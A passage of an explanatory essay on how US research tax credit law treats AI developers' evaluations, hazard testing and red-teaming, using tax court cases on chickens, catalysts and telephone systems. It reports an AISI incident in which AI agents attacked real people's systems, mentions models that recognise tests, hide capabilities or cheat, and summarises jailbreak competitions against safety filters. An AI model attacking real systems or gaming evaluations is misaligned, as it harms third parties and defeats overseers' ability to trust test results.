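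A developer could do the same with its own training recipes. It might train two small models that differ only in how they learn to refuse requests, then run both through the same standard biology tests it would use to score a finished model. Because nothing else differs, the engineers can attribute a difference in the scores to the recipe and use that result to choose between the two recipes.

Comparison is essential to experimentation. The accounting firm EY (2023) quotes the Seventh Circuit's warning that "just making a prototype model is not enough" to show experimentation. The case concerned ships, but a developer that trains several versions of a model without comparing them has the same problem.

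AISI also provides a good example of an experiment that followed an observation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff noticed unusual data transfers in July 2026 during a routine test of hacking ability, run with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI tried to find out why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted to attack other people's systems through software they relied on. The researchers replayed the scenario with some of the facts changed. In one version, they told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, and the rate of attacks did not fall.

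The researchers changed a fact and held the rest of the scenario steady, so they could see whether that fact affected the model's behaviour. The cold box study lacked this comparison. AISI has no use for a US tax credit and was not developing the model. A US developer that ran the same replay would need to connect it to a business component, which should not be difficult. For example, a line in the system prompt warning the model that its targets may be real people is a simple safeguard, but the replay suggests that it would not work. The developer would have tested an alternative and rejected it, and the credit does not depend on success.

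### The 80% rule

At least 80% of the research activities for each business component must be experimentation, measured by cost or on another reasonable basis that the company applies consistently. The remaining research then qualifies too, provided that its costs are research costs under section 174 and no exclusion applies. In the Treasury's example, a carmaker lowers a car's hood to meet government fuel economy rules. Testing alternative designs makes up 85% of the work, so the other 15% can qualify too.

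Suppose the developer of the fifth model spends $400 million on it, all on the kinds of expenses that the credit covers. Of that, $330 million goes to experimentation, $40 million to other research, and $30 million to the hazard tests. If the hazard tests are quality control testing, the calculation depends on whether their $30 million stays in the total.

The regulation is not perfectly clear about whether excluded work counts in the total. It allows the remaining activities to qualify "so long as" they are not excluded, which an examiner might read to mean that excluded work counts against the company. The Seventh Circuit held instead that the total leaves out any activity that an exclusion covers, and any activity whose costs are not section 174 research costs. Under that rule, the fraction is 330/370, or 89%, so the $40 million qualifies along with the $330 million, and the $30 million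 earns no credit. The decision binds courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin but not in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. With these figures, the developer would also pass if the tests stayed in the total, since 330/400 is 82.5%.

The result changes with the label on the tests:

| Label on the $30 million of hazard tests | Share that is experimentation | Spending that qualifies |
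|---|---|---|
| Experimentation | 360/400 = 90% | $400 million |
| Other research, not excluded | 330/400 = 82.5% | $400 million |
| Quality control testing | 330/370 = 89% | $370 million |

The hazard tests can therefore qualify as other research even if an examiner proves they were only measurements, provided the model project as a whole passes the 80% test. To deny the $30 million and the resulting credit of roughly $2 million to $3 million, the examiner would then have to show that an exclusion applies or that the tests were not research under section 174.

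A measurement qualifies as other research only if it is intended to resolve uncertainty about developing or improving the model. The sodium borohydride test would probably have met that standard, because Goeke accepted that Union Carbide was trying to resolve a real uncertainty and faulted only its method. The GA-155 test did not meet it, and neither would a hazard score that has no bearing on any open question about the model's design. The examiner could also invoke the exclusion for routine data collection.

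A developer is sometimes better off conceding that its tests were quality control. Suppose it spends $280 million on experimentation, $60 million on other research and $60 million on hazard tests. If the tests count as other research, experimentation is 280/400, or 70%, and the model as a whole fails. If they count as quality control, the Seventh Circuit's fraction is 280/340, or 82%, and $340 million qualifies.

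The company also has to prove its figures. The shipbuilder in *Little Sandy Coal* lost because it relied on arbitrary estimates and the newness of its vessels, and had no principled way to determine how much of its employees' time went into experimentation. One of its technicians estimated that 87% of production workers' time on one tanker went into items that differed from those on an earlier ship, but workers can build a new item without experimenting. An AI developer needs evidence that separates the hours its engineers spent comparing safeguards from the hours they spent running the evaluation suite.

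That evidence need not be a formal report. In 2000 the Treasury introduced a rule that would have required companies to describe their research in writing before or early in the work, but later withdrew it, according to The Tax Adviser. In *Union Carbide*, Goeke accepted testimony and informal documents as proof that engineers had learned from a long series of catalyst trials. A developer should still record what its engineers concluded from each evaluation, because the sodium borohydride project failed to qualify for lack of evidence that Union Carbide's engineers had concluded anything.

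### When the whole model fails the test

If a company's product falls short of 80%, the regulation's shrinking-back rule lets the company apply the requirements to part of the product instead. The company starts with the most significant subset of the product's elements, then tries smaller subsets until one passes or nothing smaller remains. In the Treasury's example, a motorcycle engine does not qualify as a whole, but its new carburettor may.

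Suppose a developer spends $60 million on research to update a model that it already sells. A new biology filter accounts for $25 million, of which $22 million is experimentation. The other $35 million is research but not experimentation. Experimentation is 37% of the whole update (22/60), so the update fails the experimentation test. It is 88% of the filter alone (22/25), so the filter's $25 million qualifies.

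The company needs records for the smaller part as well as for the whole. The Tax Adviser describes another shipbuilder that lost its claim on four of six designs because it could not produce evidence to isolate their experimental parts. Even a company that isolates them may have very little to claim. Goeke used the rule to separate Union Carbide's research from its ordinary production, and the company then proved only $1,045 of additional research costs.

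The IRS cannot use the shrinking-back rule to exclude research, but an examiner could reach a similar result by arguing that the hazard tests belong to a different business component. The regulation treats the widget maker's painting process as separate from the widget, and an examiner might argue that the developer's safety review is likewise a process separate from the fifth model. If that process consisted of $30 million of measurement and no experimentation, it would fail the 80% test however much experimentation went into the model. The developer would have to show that it ran the tests to develop the model, and its most persuasive evidence would be design decisions its engineers made because of the results.

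## Whether repeating an evaluation makes it routine

The developer ran the same hazard tests on its fifth model as on its fourth, so an examiner will probably call the tests routine. The statute does not define "routine", though it uses the word in two exclusions, one for routine data collection and one for routine or ordinary testing for quality control.

A test might be routine because a company runs it often, because it follows a fixed method, or because it answers no open question. The developer runs the hazard tests often and by a fixed method, but may still not know how the new model will score.

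### Which meaning the exclusions need

The meaning of "routine" matters more for data collection, because that exclusion is not limited to quality control. An examiner who loses the argument about quality control can still argue that the developer was merely collecting scores.

How often an evaluation is repeated should not by itself decide whether it is routine. In the United States Tax Court's ruling on Union Carbide's furnace trial, frequent measurement helped the company. Judge Goeke agreed that the work went beyond routine data collection because the engineers took some readings they did not normally take, took others more often than usual, and analysed them to learn whether the treatment worked.

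A fixed method has slightly more support as a sign of routine testing, because Buch relied in *Leon Max* on the garment tests being standardised. But experiments usually need a fixed method too. If the developer used different questions to test two versions of a filter, it could not tell whether a change in score came from the filter or the questions.

The remaining reading, that an evaluation is routine when it has no open question, would leave the exclusions with very little effect, because such work already fails the uncertainty requirement. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether the company would have collected the same data anyway. A project can have an open question and still include measurements that the company takes every week for other reasons. Excluding those measurements would give the word "routine" a meaning beyond the uncertainty requirement, and it fits the reasons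 that judges have given.

### The poultry trials

The most recent decision on the point, the U.S. Tax Court's *Gary C. George and Robin A. George v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2026), concerned chickens. George's of Missouri raised birds for a family business that processed about 3.5 million of them a week. Gary George owned the company, so its research credits passed to the tax returns that he filed with his wife. The company claimed $63 million of feed for test flocks from 2012 to 2014 as research spending. Judge Greaves allowed $14.3 million:

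| Trial | What the company said it wanted to learn | Spending allowed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinomycin, 2012 | Whether a higher dose, with other drugs, would control a gut parasite | None | Feed records showed the old dose |
| HatchPak and Tylan, 2012 | Whether a vaccine and an antibiotic together would control the parasite | $5.1 million | Nobody knew how the combination would work on these farms |
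| HatchPak and Tylan, 2013 | The same | None | The 2012 trial had answered the question |
| Floramax, 2012–13 | Whether a probiotic would improve gut health | None | It was research, but no record identified the test flocks |
| Sporulin and Calsporin, 2013 | Whether either of two other probiotics would do so | $7.3 million | The company compared the birds with earlier flocks |
| Phytase, 2012 | The best dose of a digestive enzyme | None | Feed records showed a constant dose |
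| Vaccine methods, 2012–13 | How best to give a vaccine for a respiratory disease | None | No witness could say in which year the trials took place |
| Vaccine priming, 2014 | Whether a milder vaccine given first would reduce side effects | $1.5 million | Records identified the flocks under 6 of 133 contracts |
| Vaxxitek, 2012–14 | The lowest effective dose of another vaccine | None | No record showed the doses or the flocks |
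| Ross 708, 2014 | Whether a new breed would do better than the usual one | $0.4 million | The company raised the two breeds side by side |

The IRS argued that even the successful trials were routine. It compared them to the paint nozzles in the Treasury's example, because the company had bought products and checked that they worked as the sellers promised. Greaves disagreed. The sellers had tested their products on small numbers of birds in clean laboratories, and experts for both sides agreed that such results do not readily carry over to commercial farms. Citing earlier cases, he wrote that testing that is "necessary to resolve an uncertainty is not routine testing".

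The company recorded the weight, deaths and illnesses of every flock, whether or not it was running a trial. The U.S. Tax Court still held that the trials went beyond routine data collection, because veterinarians had examined dead birds more often than usual and the company had analysed the results differently from its ordinary figures. Greaves contrasted this with "trend monitoring", in which the company watched those figures for problems.

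### Old results as a control

The IRS also objected that several trials had no control group. Greaves accepted the company's records of earlier flocks on the same farms as a substitute. An AI developer could use its fourth model's scores in the same way, but only if it gives the fifth model the same tests, so repeating them would be part of the experiment.

The comparison is less exact for AI. The poultry company added a treatment and otherwise kept to its usual process, whereas two successive models may differ in dozens of ways. But Greaves did not insist that everything else stay the same. The IRS complained that some flocks had received several additives at once, so nobody could isolate the effect of any one. He replied that the company wanted to know whether the treatment worked in its ordinary production, where medications changed constantly. A developer that tests a new filter on its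 whole live service could make the same argument.

The Ross 708 trial is the closest parallel to running an old evaluation suite on a new model. The company raised the new breed, Ross 708, on the same farm as its usual breed, Cobb 500, and gave both the same feed. It used its standard methods because it wanted to know how the new breed would do under them. The U.S. Tax Court called this trial the "cleanest example of the scientific method" in the case, and allowed the cost of feeding the Cobb 500 birds as well. By analogy, a developer that reran the suite on its fourth model alongside its fifth might claim the cost of testing both.

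The parallel holds only if the developer has a choice to make. The poultry company was deciding which breed to raise, and it switched its large birds to Ross 708 after the trial.

### Repeating a success

The company lost its claim for the second year of using HatchPak and Tylan together because the first year had gone well. In 2012, it gave the combination to flocks under 14 contracts, and the birds gained an average of 0.1 pound more than earlier flocks. The production manager saw no sign that the treatment would stop working, and the veterinarian said that it had "worked like a charm". In 2013, the company followed the same procedure with flocks under 20 contracts, but the birds' average weight fell.

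The Georges argued that the failure proved the question was still open. Greaves replied that uncertainty has to exist when the research begins, and that he could not accept "a post hoc justification" based on a failure nobody had expected. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that reran its hazard tests expecting a pass, got a surprising failure, and then called the rerun research. The failure may create uncertainty about what to do next, so later work on the safeguards could still qualify.

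The ruling is a little harsh, because Greaves found that the parasite evolved every year and that the company rotated its drugs for that reason. But the veterinarian had testified that resistance was uncommon with these treatments, and the Georges never claimed that the company had set out to investigate resistance. They described the same uncertainty for both years. Before repeating a test, a developer should therefore write down why the last result might no longer hold.

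Most of the 2013 feed qualified, though not as a test of the old treatment, because flocks under 18 of the 20 contracts were also receiving Sporulin or Calsporin, which the company had not tried before. The U.S. Tax Court allowed their feed as part of the probiotic trials. Similarly, a developer might rerun familiar hazard tests on a model with an untried filter and claim the cost as a test of the filter.

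### Research that a company finds in its files

Gary George had never heard of the research credit until his accountants suggested a study of the company's activities. The company hired consultants in August 2014 and claimed its credits on amended returns filed between 2015 and 2017. Greaves asked whether the research or the study had come first. He refused to rely on the consultants' word about which flocks had been in a trial, but he did not reject the claims merely because they were late.

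The phytase claim is the clearest warning. The Georges said that the company's nutritionist had varied the enzyme's dose to find the best one, and that flocks under 232 contracts had received experimental doses. The company's recipes showed 0.4 pound per ton of feed throughout the supposed trial, within the range it had used since 2010. The nutritionist had sent feed to a laboratory and examined birds for weak bones, but Greaves could not find that a trial had taken place.

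An AI developer keeps much more detailed records of this kind. Suppose the developer claims that its engineers compared five settings of a biology filter over 40 runs of the evaluation suite. If the saved configuration files show the same setting in all 40 runs, the examiner can make the phytase argument without calling a witness.

### The catalyst runs

Repetition did not disqualify Union Carbide's other successful project, which involved 19 production runs. The company had developed UCAT-J, a polyethylene catalyst more than four times as active as its existing one, M-1. It had already run UCAT-J at its Star plant in Louisiana in 1992 and 1993, and it claimed the credit for further runs there in 1994 and 1995.

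The IRS argued that nothing remained to be learned because the company had already made saleable plastic with UCAT-J. The United States Tax Court accepted that the company was confident of eventual success but found that it did not yet know how to design the process at full size. The reactors at Star held about 825 times as much material as the pilot reactor. At that scale, static electricity caused sheets of fused plastic to form, which could shut a reactor down.

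The engineers changed the process as they went. After sticky resin blocked the equipment in the third run, they lowered the pressure of the ethylene gas and added extra doses of a chemical that activates the catalyst. The next three runs went better, and the engineers lowered the pressure further in later runs. A successful run of a product did not guarantee that the next would succeed. A one-day run of one moulding resin met all its objectives, but the next run of that resin produced 825,000 pounds of substandard plastic.

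Union Carbide's policy required at least two successful experimental runs, and preferably three, before it treated a new product as commercial. One of its expert witnesses called this "rule of three" reasonable because one or two trouble-free runs did not give enough assurance that the plant could manage without its research staff. Goeke described the rule and accepted the project, but did not expressly adopt the rule as a legal test.

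He could hardly have done so, since a company cannot create uncertainty by adopting a policy. Still, a rule written in advance is evidence that the company's engineers had reasons to distrust a single success. The poultry company had no such rule, and its own staff thought the question was settled. Union Carbide's engineers also had a list of unsolved problems and kept adjusting the process to deal with them.

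A developer might likewise require three clean tests of a new safeguard on the full-size model before relying on it. If earlier versions failed at that scale and the engineers are still making changes, the developer is in much the same position as Union Carbide. If the first two tests are clean and nothing has changed since, the third looks more like the 2013 poultry trial.

### What a repeated test can still reveal about a model

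A developer would most naturally argue that a new model can behave differently from the last one. The U.S. Tax Court accepted a similar argument about chickens. A related business in Virginia had already succeeded with the Ross 708 breed, but the court held that this did not settle how the breed would do under different local conditions. It also held that the company's experience of priming breeding hens with a vaccine did not settle the question for birds raised for meat, which live much shorter lives.

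The argument that a repeated evaluation is not routine is strong if the fifth model was trained with a new method or can use tools that the fourth could not. If the developer has only reworded the system prompt for one customer, and the change gives engineers no reason to doubt the earlier scores, the argument is weak.

Some repetition is necessary because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular request 1% of the time, a single try will almost always miss the problem, but 100 independent tries have about a 63% chance of revealing it at least once. Repeating the request also lets the developer estimate how often the dangerous answer occurs, which it could not do by asking once.

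Other tests lose their value as models improve. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) gives the example of time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete by the time they take a person. Most of the tasks in the original measure took people eight hours or less, so METR needed new ones to keep up with the models. Once a model passes nearly every task in a suite, running the suite on a more capable successor reveals little, and the developer will struggle to say what uncertainty the rerun was meant to resolve.

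The developer would have a better claim for designing a harder test, which can be expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks that would each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task to set a human baseline would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million.

A pass may also be misleading, because a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use, or it might hide what it can do. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR dealt with this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release, using AI to review the model's reasoning. METR concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, but the review also caught many cases of cheating. A developer that investigates its scores in this way is doing much more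 than collecting them, but it would still have to connect the investigation to a decision about the model's design.

### An evaluation suite that runs by itself

The developer's case is weakest for tests whose results nobody examines. Suppose $10 million of the $30 million bill went on an automated evaluation suite. The developer saved 200 checkpoints while training the fifth model, and a script ran the same tests on each one, at $50,000 per checkpoint. The script alerted the engineers when a score fell below a minimum, which happened for ten checkpoints. Nobody examined the other 190 results.

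The developer could argue that the 190 passes, which cost $9.5 million, protected the training because the engineers would have changed course after a bad score. But the poultry company would also have acted if its weekly figures had shown a disease outbreak, and Greaves distinguished such monitoring from a trial. Union Carbide's sodium borohydride project did not qualify for a similar reason, since nobody analysed the readings.

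The developer could then get no credit for the $9.5 million if the passes are routine data collection, because such work cannot qualify even under the 80% rule.

Automation alone does not make an evaluation routine. Suppose the 200 checkpoints came from 20 training recipes, and the script used the scores to pick the safest recipe. The software would be comparing alternatives as the engineers designed it to, and the regulation does not require a person to inspect every trial. Checkpoints from a single unchanged training run are harder to describe as alternatives.

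The ten alerts could also lead to research. The engineers might rerun the same script on altered versions of the model to test an explanation for a low score.

### Records that would separate the two

An experiment and a routine check may use the same script, so the developer needs records of why it ran the tests. Testimony years later may not be enough. In the poultry case, technicians tried attaching laser pointers to the leaf blowers they used to spray a vaccine, then putting the vaccine in the birds' drinking water. They compared the results and found that the water gave more even protection. This sounds like an experiment, but the U.S. Tax Court allowed no credit for it because no witness could say whether it took place in 2012 or 2013.

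Other claims succeeded because small details identified the birds involved. Feed recipes with numbers in the 800s identified the flocks that received HatchPak, and a breed code identified the Ross 708 birds. Floramax was given in water, so no special recipe identified those flocks, and the company lost that claim even though Greaves accepted that the trial was research.

An AI developer can attach similar labels to its test runs at little cost. For each group of runs, the most useful records would be:

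- the question that was open beforehand, and why earlier results did not answer it
- the checkpoint, safeguards and system prompt that the engineers tested, and what they changed from the previous run
- the model or version they used for comparison
- what they concluded and what they did about it, even after a pass
- the date and the cost.

An automated suite usually records the configuration, date and cost. The open question and the conclusion have to come from the engineers, or from a written plan that explains how software will use the scores. Union Carbide's staff wrote detailed plans for their experimental runs, but not for ordinary production, and kept a notebook on each experimental run.

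The developer should also label each group of runs in its records with the model, safeguard or evaluation suite that its tax return lists as the business component in Section G of Form 6765. The choice of component can affect how much spending qualifies. The Georges said their company was trying to produce a better chicken, and Greaves agreed. If he had found that it was only trying to produce the same chicken more cheaply, the feed the birds would have eaten anyway would not have qualified.

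Finally, the developer needs records from earlier years, because the simplified method compares this year's research spending with that of the previous three years. The Georges' consultants had no figures for 2009 to 2011, so they assumed that research had made up the same share of feed costs as it did later, about 10%. The U.S. Tax Court rejected the estimate and treated the company as having done no qualified research in those years. That limited the credit to 6% of the spending the court allowed, or at most about $860,000, compared with the $4.5 million the company had claimed. A developer that starts labelling its test runs only with its fifth model could have the same trouble proving what it spent on research for the fourth.

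## Whether red-teaming is research or debugging

An examiner would find it harder to call red-teaming routine than to call an evaluation suite routine, because red-team testers often choose each attempt based on the last one. But red teams look for faults so that engineers can fix them, and programmers call that debugging. The regulation in the eCFR lists "debugging flaws in a business component" among the activities that the Treasury deems to occur after commercial production begins, and none of those activities qualify for the research credit.

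### Four kinds of red-teaming

Developers use the term for at least four activities:

| Activity | What is uncertain at the start | What the developer compares | What it does with a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended search by experts | Whether the model has serious weaknesses that nobody has thought to test for | Often nothing, unless the experts attack two versions of the model or its safeguards | Engineers reproduce the failure, work out how general it is, and decide whether to change anything |
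| Automated search by other models | Whether software can find failures that people missed, and how often they occur | Failure rates, sometimes across several versions | Software sorts the failures, engineers study a sample, and some become training examples |
| Public competition or bounty | Whether a large number of outsiders can defeat a safeguard that insiders could not | Usually one safeguard against many attackers | The developer confirms the report, pays the finder, and repairs or redesigns the safeguard |
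| Replaying a bank of known attacks | Whether a new version still resists old attacks | The new score with earlier scores | A failure sends engineers back to the safeguard, and a pass goes into the file |

A long and inventive search may still not evaluate alternatives in the legal sense, because the alternatives have to be ways of building the product. An expert who tries 40 attacks on one model has tested only one design. But in its explanation of the 2004 regulation, the IRS wrote that a company need not consider more than one alternative, provided it designed the process to evaluate that one. A company therefore has a better claim to the credit when its experts attack a proposed filter to help decide whether to adopt it than when they look for anything wrong with the model.

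*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's work on one set of filters, which combined several of these activities. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months, and none succeeded.

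The prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power, so the engineers built a new version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model without the filters and 4.4% with them. The new filters raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computing use by 23.7%. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a protected model to the public for about a week. Of the 339 people who took part, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them using a single method for all of them.

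Red-teaming can be part of an experiment even if it finds no failure. Nobody won the prize in the invited search, but the search can reasonably be considered part of an experiment because Anthropic was testing a particular safeguard and went on to build and measure a different version.

A much larger competition can still tell a developer less about design. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition that targeted 22 AI agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get an agent to break its rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The organisers then turned some of the successful attacks into a standard test and ran it on 19 models. Those attacks began as discoveries and became test items that a developer might replay for years. The successes show that the agents were vulnerable, but a developer would need further work to learn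 which change to its own agent would help.

Under another Treasury regulation, section 1.41-2(e), a company can count a payment to an outsider as a research expense only if the two agreed on the work beforehand and the company must pay even if the research fails. A bounty that depends on a successful attack would probably not meet the second condition. Paying invited experts by the hour avoids this problem, although the 65% limit on outside fees still applies.

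### How far the debugging rule reaches

Read literally, the rule covers debugging at any time. If an engineer fixes a fault in a model in March and the model goes on sale in June, the Treasury treats the work as if it happened after production began.

The rule's history partly supports this reading. A 1998 draft listed "debugging or correcting flaws". When the Treasury issued the final rule in January 2001, the IRS explained that debugging should be "conclusively presumed" to come after production begins, but it removed "correcting flaws" from the list because many pre-production activities could fit that description.

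The IRS therefore thought that a company could correct flaws during development and still be doing research. It did not say how to distinguish this from debugging. One sensible reading is that debugging makes a product do what its design already requires, while correcting a flaw can include changing the design. If a red team gets past a filter because somebody forgot to switch it on for one group of users, switching it on is debugging. If the filter is running as designed and the attack still works, the engineers may need a different design.

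Companies remained unhappy with the exclusion. When the Treasury reconsidered the regulation later in 2001, the IRS kept the rules, saying they closely followed the legislative history. In 2004 the IRS again declined to add detail, saying the exclusion could apply to too many different situations, but it did state that the exclusion does not cover activities that otherwise satisfy the requirements for qualified research.

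That sentence is good evidence that the Treasury did not want examiners to reject a real experiment merely because engineers called it debugging. A developer could also quote it to argue that debugging qualifies whenever it is also an experiment, but that argument is probably too broad. Congress excluded research after commercial production and must have meant to exclude some work that would otherwise have qualified. The sentence also comes from an explanation of the regulation, not from the regulation itself.

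The Treasury's list also includes troubleshooting, but only where it involves "detecting faults in production equipment or processes". That could cover an engineer looking for the server that is failing to load a filter, but it does not naturally describe experts trying to get dangerous advice out of a new model.

### Bug reports that helped a company win

The U.S. Tax Court's *Suder, Eric G., et al. v. Comm* (2014) is the most helpful decision for a developer that red-teams its models before release. It concerned Estech Systems, which designed telephone systems for small businesses. Its laboratory tested each prototype and wrote a report on every bug. Engineers reproduced the bugs, fixed them in order of priority, and sent the prototype back for retesting. The most thorough round usually took four to six weeks. Staff then used the product in their own office, and the company tried to find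 at least 20 to 25 outside businesses to test it before commercial production.

The IRS argued that debugging products already in customers' hands was not research. Judge Vasquez agreed, and said the same of debugging any product that was ready for sale or met the company's basic requirements. But he found that such work made up less than 20% of the activity on each of the 12 sample projects the parties had chosen. He held that 11 of the 12 were qualified research, all except a project that only let users change the look of a program.

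Vasquez wrote that the company's records of planning, testing and bug fixing showed that it had not known the right design at the outset. He also accepted the company's own estimates of research time, which included repairing bugs in prototypes but left out maintenance.

The decision is hard to reconcile with the literal reading of the debugging rule, under which all debugging comes after production by definition. On that reading, Vasquez would have had to subtract months of laboratory repairs. But the decision is not a ruling on the literal reading, because the IRS seems to have applied the exclusion only to products that customers were using.

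An examiner may start with a less generous view. In its audit guidelines for software, the IRS rates "detecting flaws and bugs" as high-risk, which means such work usually fails to qualify. The IRS explains that this work generally verifies that the software "was programmed as intended and works correctly". It also classifies patches for security problems in released software as maintenance, another high-risk category.

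That explanation fits a misconfigured filter much better than a trained model. Programmers do not write a model's refusals line by line, so engineers have no intended code to check against. When a red team persuades a model to give dangerous advice, every line of the software may be working correctly, and the engineers still have to find out why training did not produce the behaviour they wanted.

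### A bug as a failed experiment

Wanchoo and Humphries, the two KPMG specialists, go further in their January 2026 article for Bloomberg Government. They expect programmers who use AI to generate code to report many more bugs, and they suggest treating "the generated code will work" as a hypothesis. A bug then disproves the hypothesis, and the debugging that follows becomes a new experiment.

*Model Evaluations and Red-Teaming under the Research Credit* compares red-teaming to a car crash test. Engineers use a computer simulation to design a chassis and predict that it will be safe in a frontal collision at 40 miles an hour. They crash a prototype, and one of the roof pillars buckles in a way the simulation did not predict. Instead of only repairing the dent, the engineers study high-speed film and metal samples, ask whether the material was too brittle, and test new versions until one works.

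A developer could apply the same argument to red-teaming. The hypothesis would be that the model's safeguards hold, a successful attack would disprove it, and the repair would be the new experiment.

An office supplies wholesaler made a simpler version of this argument in the Seventh Circuit case *United Stationers, Inc. v. United States of America* (1998). It had turned a commercial software package into eight programs for its own business. It cited a dictionary that defined an experiment as a test to discover something unknown, and argued that debugging met that definition. The judges replied that debugging "amounts simply to fine-tuning computer operating instructions" and that experimentation requires something more. The U.S. Tax Court repeated the point in *Eustace v. Commissioner* (2001), a case about a maker of insurance software that had spent 1992 debugging a version its customers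 had already tested.

These decisions carry less authority than they once did. The judges in both cases required research to go beyond the existing state of computer science, a standard the Treasury has since dropped. The Seventh Circuit also looked for doubt about whether the company could develop the programs at all, whereas doubt about their design is now enough. But its remark about debugging concerned the experimentation requirement, which Congress has kept, so an examiner can still quote it.

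A developer could also distinguish its work from these cases on their facts. The wholesaler's records described doubts about whether the programs would save money, but not about how to write them. In *Eustace*, a programmer testified that he "could immediately know whether something could be made to work". Engineers trying to make a model refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones can seldom tell immediately whether an approach will work.

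The first step of the KPMG argument, which treats "the fifth model is safe" as a hypothesis, is the weakest. Every programmer hopes that new code will work. If that hope is a hypothesis, then every typing error is a failed experiment, and the requirement to identify an uncertainty and an alternative means very little. "The fifth model is safe" is too vague in the same way. Engineers can test a more specific claim about a design, such as that five thousand more training examples will halve the number of successful attacks without increasing refusals of harmless questions.

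The next step in the argument is that a bug disproves the hypothesis, but it may do so without anyone learning why the hypothesis was wrong. Suppose an automated search produces 400 successful attacks, and the developer records the total, investigates none of them, and releases the model with a warning. Union Carbide likewise had sodium borohydride readings that nobody analysed.

The claim that debugging is a new experiment is true of only some debugging. Wanchoo and Humphries's crash-test example is persuasive because it includes an investigation, with film, metal samples and rebuilt prototypes. If the engineers had found that a mechanic had left out a bolt, they would have put one in and learned nothing about the design of the chassis. The analogy also assumes that the car is still a prototype, so it does not cover a company that discovers the weak pillar after the car has gone on sale.

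The KPMG paper also raises the question of whether companies could rename their bug tickets, for example from "Bug: Page crashes" to "Failed Experiment: AI-generated concurrency model causes deadlock". The new title would not change what the engineers did. Estech won its case because of what its records contained, even though it called them bug reports.

The description that Wanchoo and Humphries want under the new title is more useful. It would set out the hypothesis, the test that disproved it, and the question that remained open. An accurate description written by the engineers at the time is good evidence under any title, but if consultants add it years later, an examiner will reasonably ask why nobody mentioned a hypothesis before.

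Another suggestion is to track how much code a programmer rewrites, as a possible sign of experimentation. This is poor evidence by itself because, according to the IRS guidelines, software requirements often change during a project, and a programmer may have to rewrite a lot of code for that reason alone.

### Building a new safeguard

A developer has its strongest claim when a finding leads it to design a new safeguard. The Treasury regulation in the eCFR gives a similar example. A food company wants to shred a product more finely, but its current blade material breaks when machined thinner. The company tries various designs and materials until it learns what will work, and this is qualified research. The breakage revealed the problem, and the research consisted of finding a design that solved it.

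Suppose the developer of the fifth model spends $6 million on red-teaming and what follows from it:

- $2 million pays experts to search for weaknesses, and they find 50.
- $0.5 million pays engineers to correct wrong settings, which caused 30 of the 50.
- $1 million goes on working out why the other 20 occurred.
- $2.5 million goes on building three new safeguards and comparing them.

The last two items, $3.5 million in all, fairly clearly involved a process of experimentation. The engineers did not know what design would work, so they formed explanations and tested alternatives. Correcting the settings is debugging in the ordinary sense, and the developer should leave that $0.5 million out of its claim.

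The search is difficult to classify. If the developer planned it as a test of the model's proposed safeguards, it may be part of the experiment. If the experts were looking for anything that might go wrong, it may be only "other research", which can qualify under the 80% rule when enough of the remaining work is experimentation. Whether it does depends on which business component the developer names. If the developer names the safeguards, experimentation is 3.5/5.5, or 64%, so the search does not qualify and the developer would have to shrink its claim back to the $3.5 million. If it names the whole model, on which it spent hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly for experimentation, the $2 million spent on the search can qualify as well.

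Calling the search debugging would hurt the developer more than calling it mere measurement, because the 80% rule cannot make excluded work qualify. The developer would lose the $2 million no matter which component it named. The best protection is a plan, written before the search, listing the safeguards the experts will test and what the engineers might change.

Even the bank of known attacks can become part of an experiment at this stage if the engineers use it to compare the three safeguards. They should hold some attacks back until the end, because a safeguard adjusted to stop one list of attacks may do much worse on another.

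## When commercial production of an AI model begins

A company cannot claim the research credit for an experiment it runs after commercial production of the business component begins, even if the experiment is well designed. This limit matters for AI developers because they test their models before, during and after release.

Suppose the developer spent $18 million of its $30 million hazard-test bill before its engineers adopted the fifth model as their everyday coding tool, $9 million between then and the public release, and $3 million afterwards. The developer would say that production began at the release, while an examiner might say it began when the engineers adopted the model. At a credit rate of about 8%, the $9 million spent between those dates is worth roughly $720,000 in credit.

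### Two ways to reach production

Under the regulation in the eCFR, commercial production begins once the company has developed the component far enough that either of these is true:

- The component is "ready for commercial sale or use".
- It meets the company's "basic functional and economic requirements" for its sale or use.

Since either is enough, the developer has to show that neither was true when it ran the tests. Showing that it had no customers yet is not sufficient. The tyre maker in the Treasury's example never meant to sell its belts, but its final tests still came too late to qualify because the design already met its requirements.

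The Treasury also treats certain activities as coming after production begins, regardless of when they happen. Besides debugging, these include preproduction planning for a finished component, tooling up, and trial production runs. Shortly before a release, a developer may estimate how many servers it needs, load the model onto them, and let in a few customers to see how the service handles traffic. An examiner could match each of these steps to an item on the list, so the developer should record their cost separately from the cost of testing how the model behaves. The Treasury makes an exception for some clinical drug testing but none for AI.

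A product and the process for making it can reach production at different times. A company that has finished a product may still be doing research on how to manufacture it, if that research meets all the requirements on its own and the process is not yet ready. For AI, the closest equivalent to a manufacturing process is probably the system that runs the model on servers and delivers its answers. A developer could finish a model in May and still be experimenting in July with ways to run it on a cheaper chip.

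### The IRS's cut-off for software

More precise dates for software appear in the IRS's *Guidance on Amortization of Specified Research or Experimental Expenditures under Section 174* (2023), also known as Notice 2023-63. Testing software, and fixing the defects that the tests reveal, counts as software development only up to a certain point:

- If the company developed the software for its own business, testing stops counting when the company places it in service.
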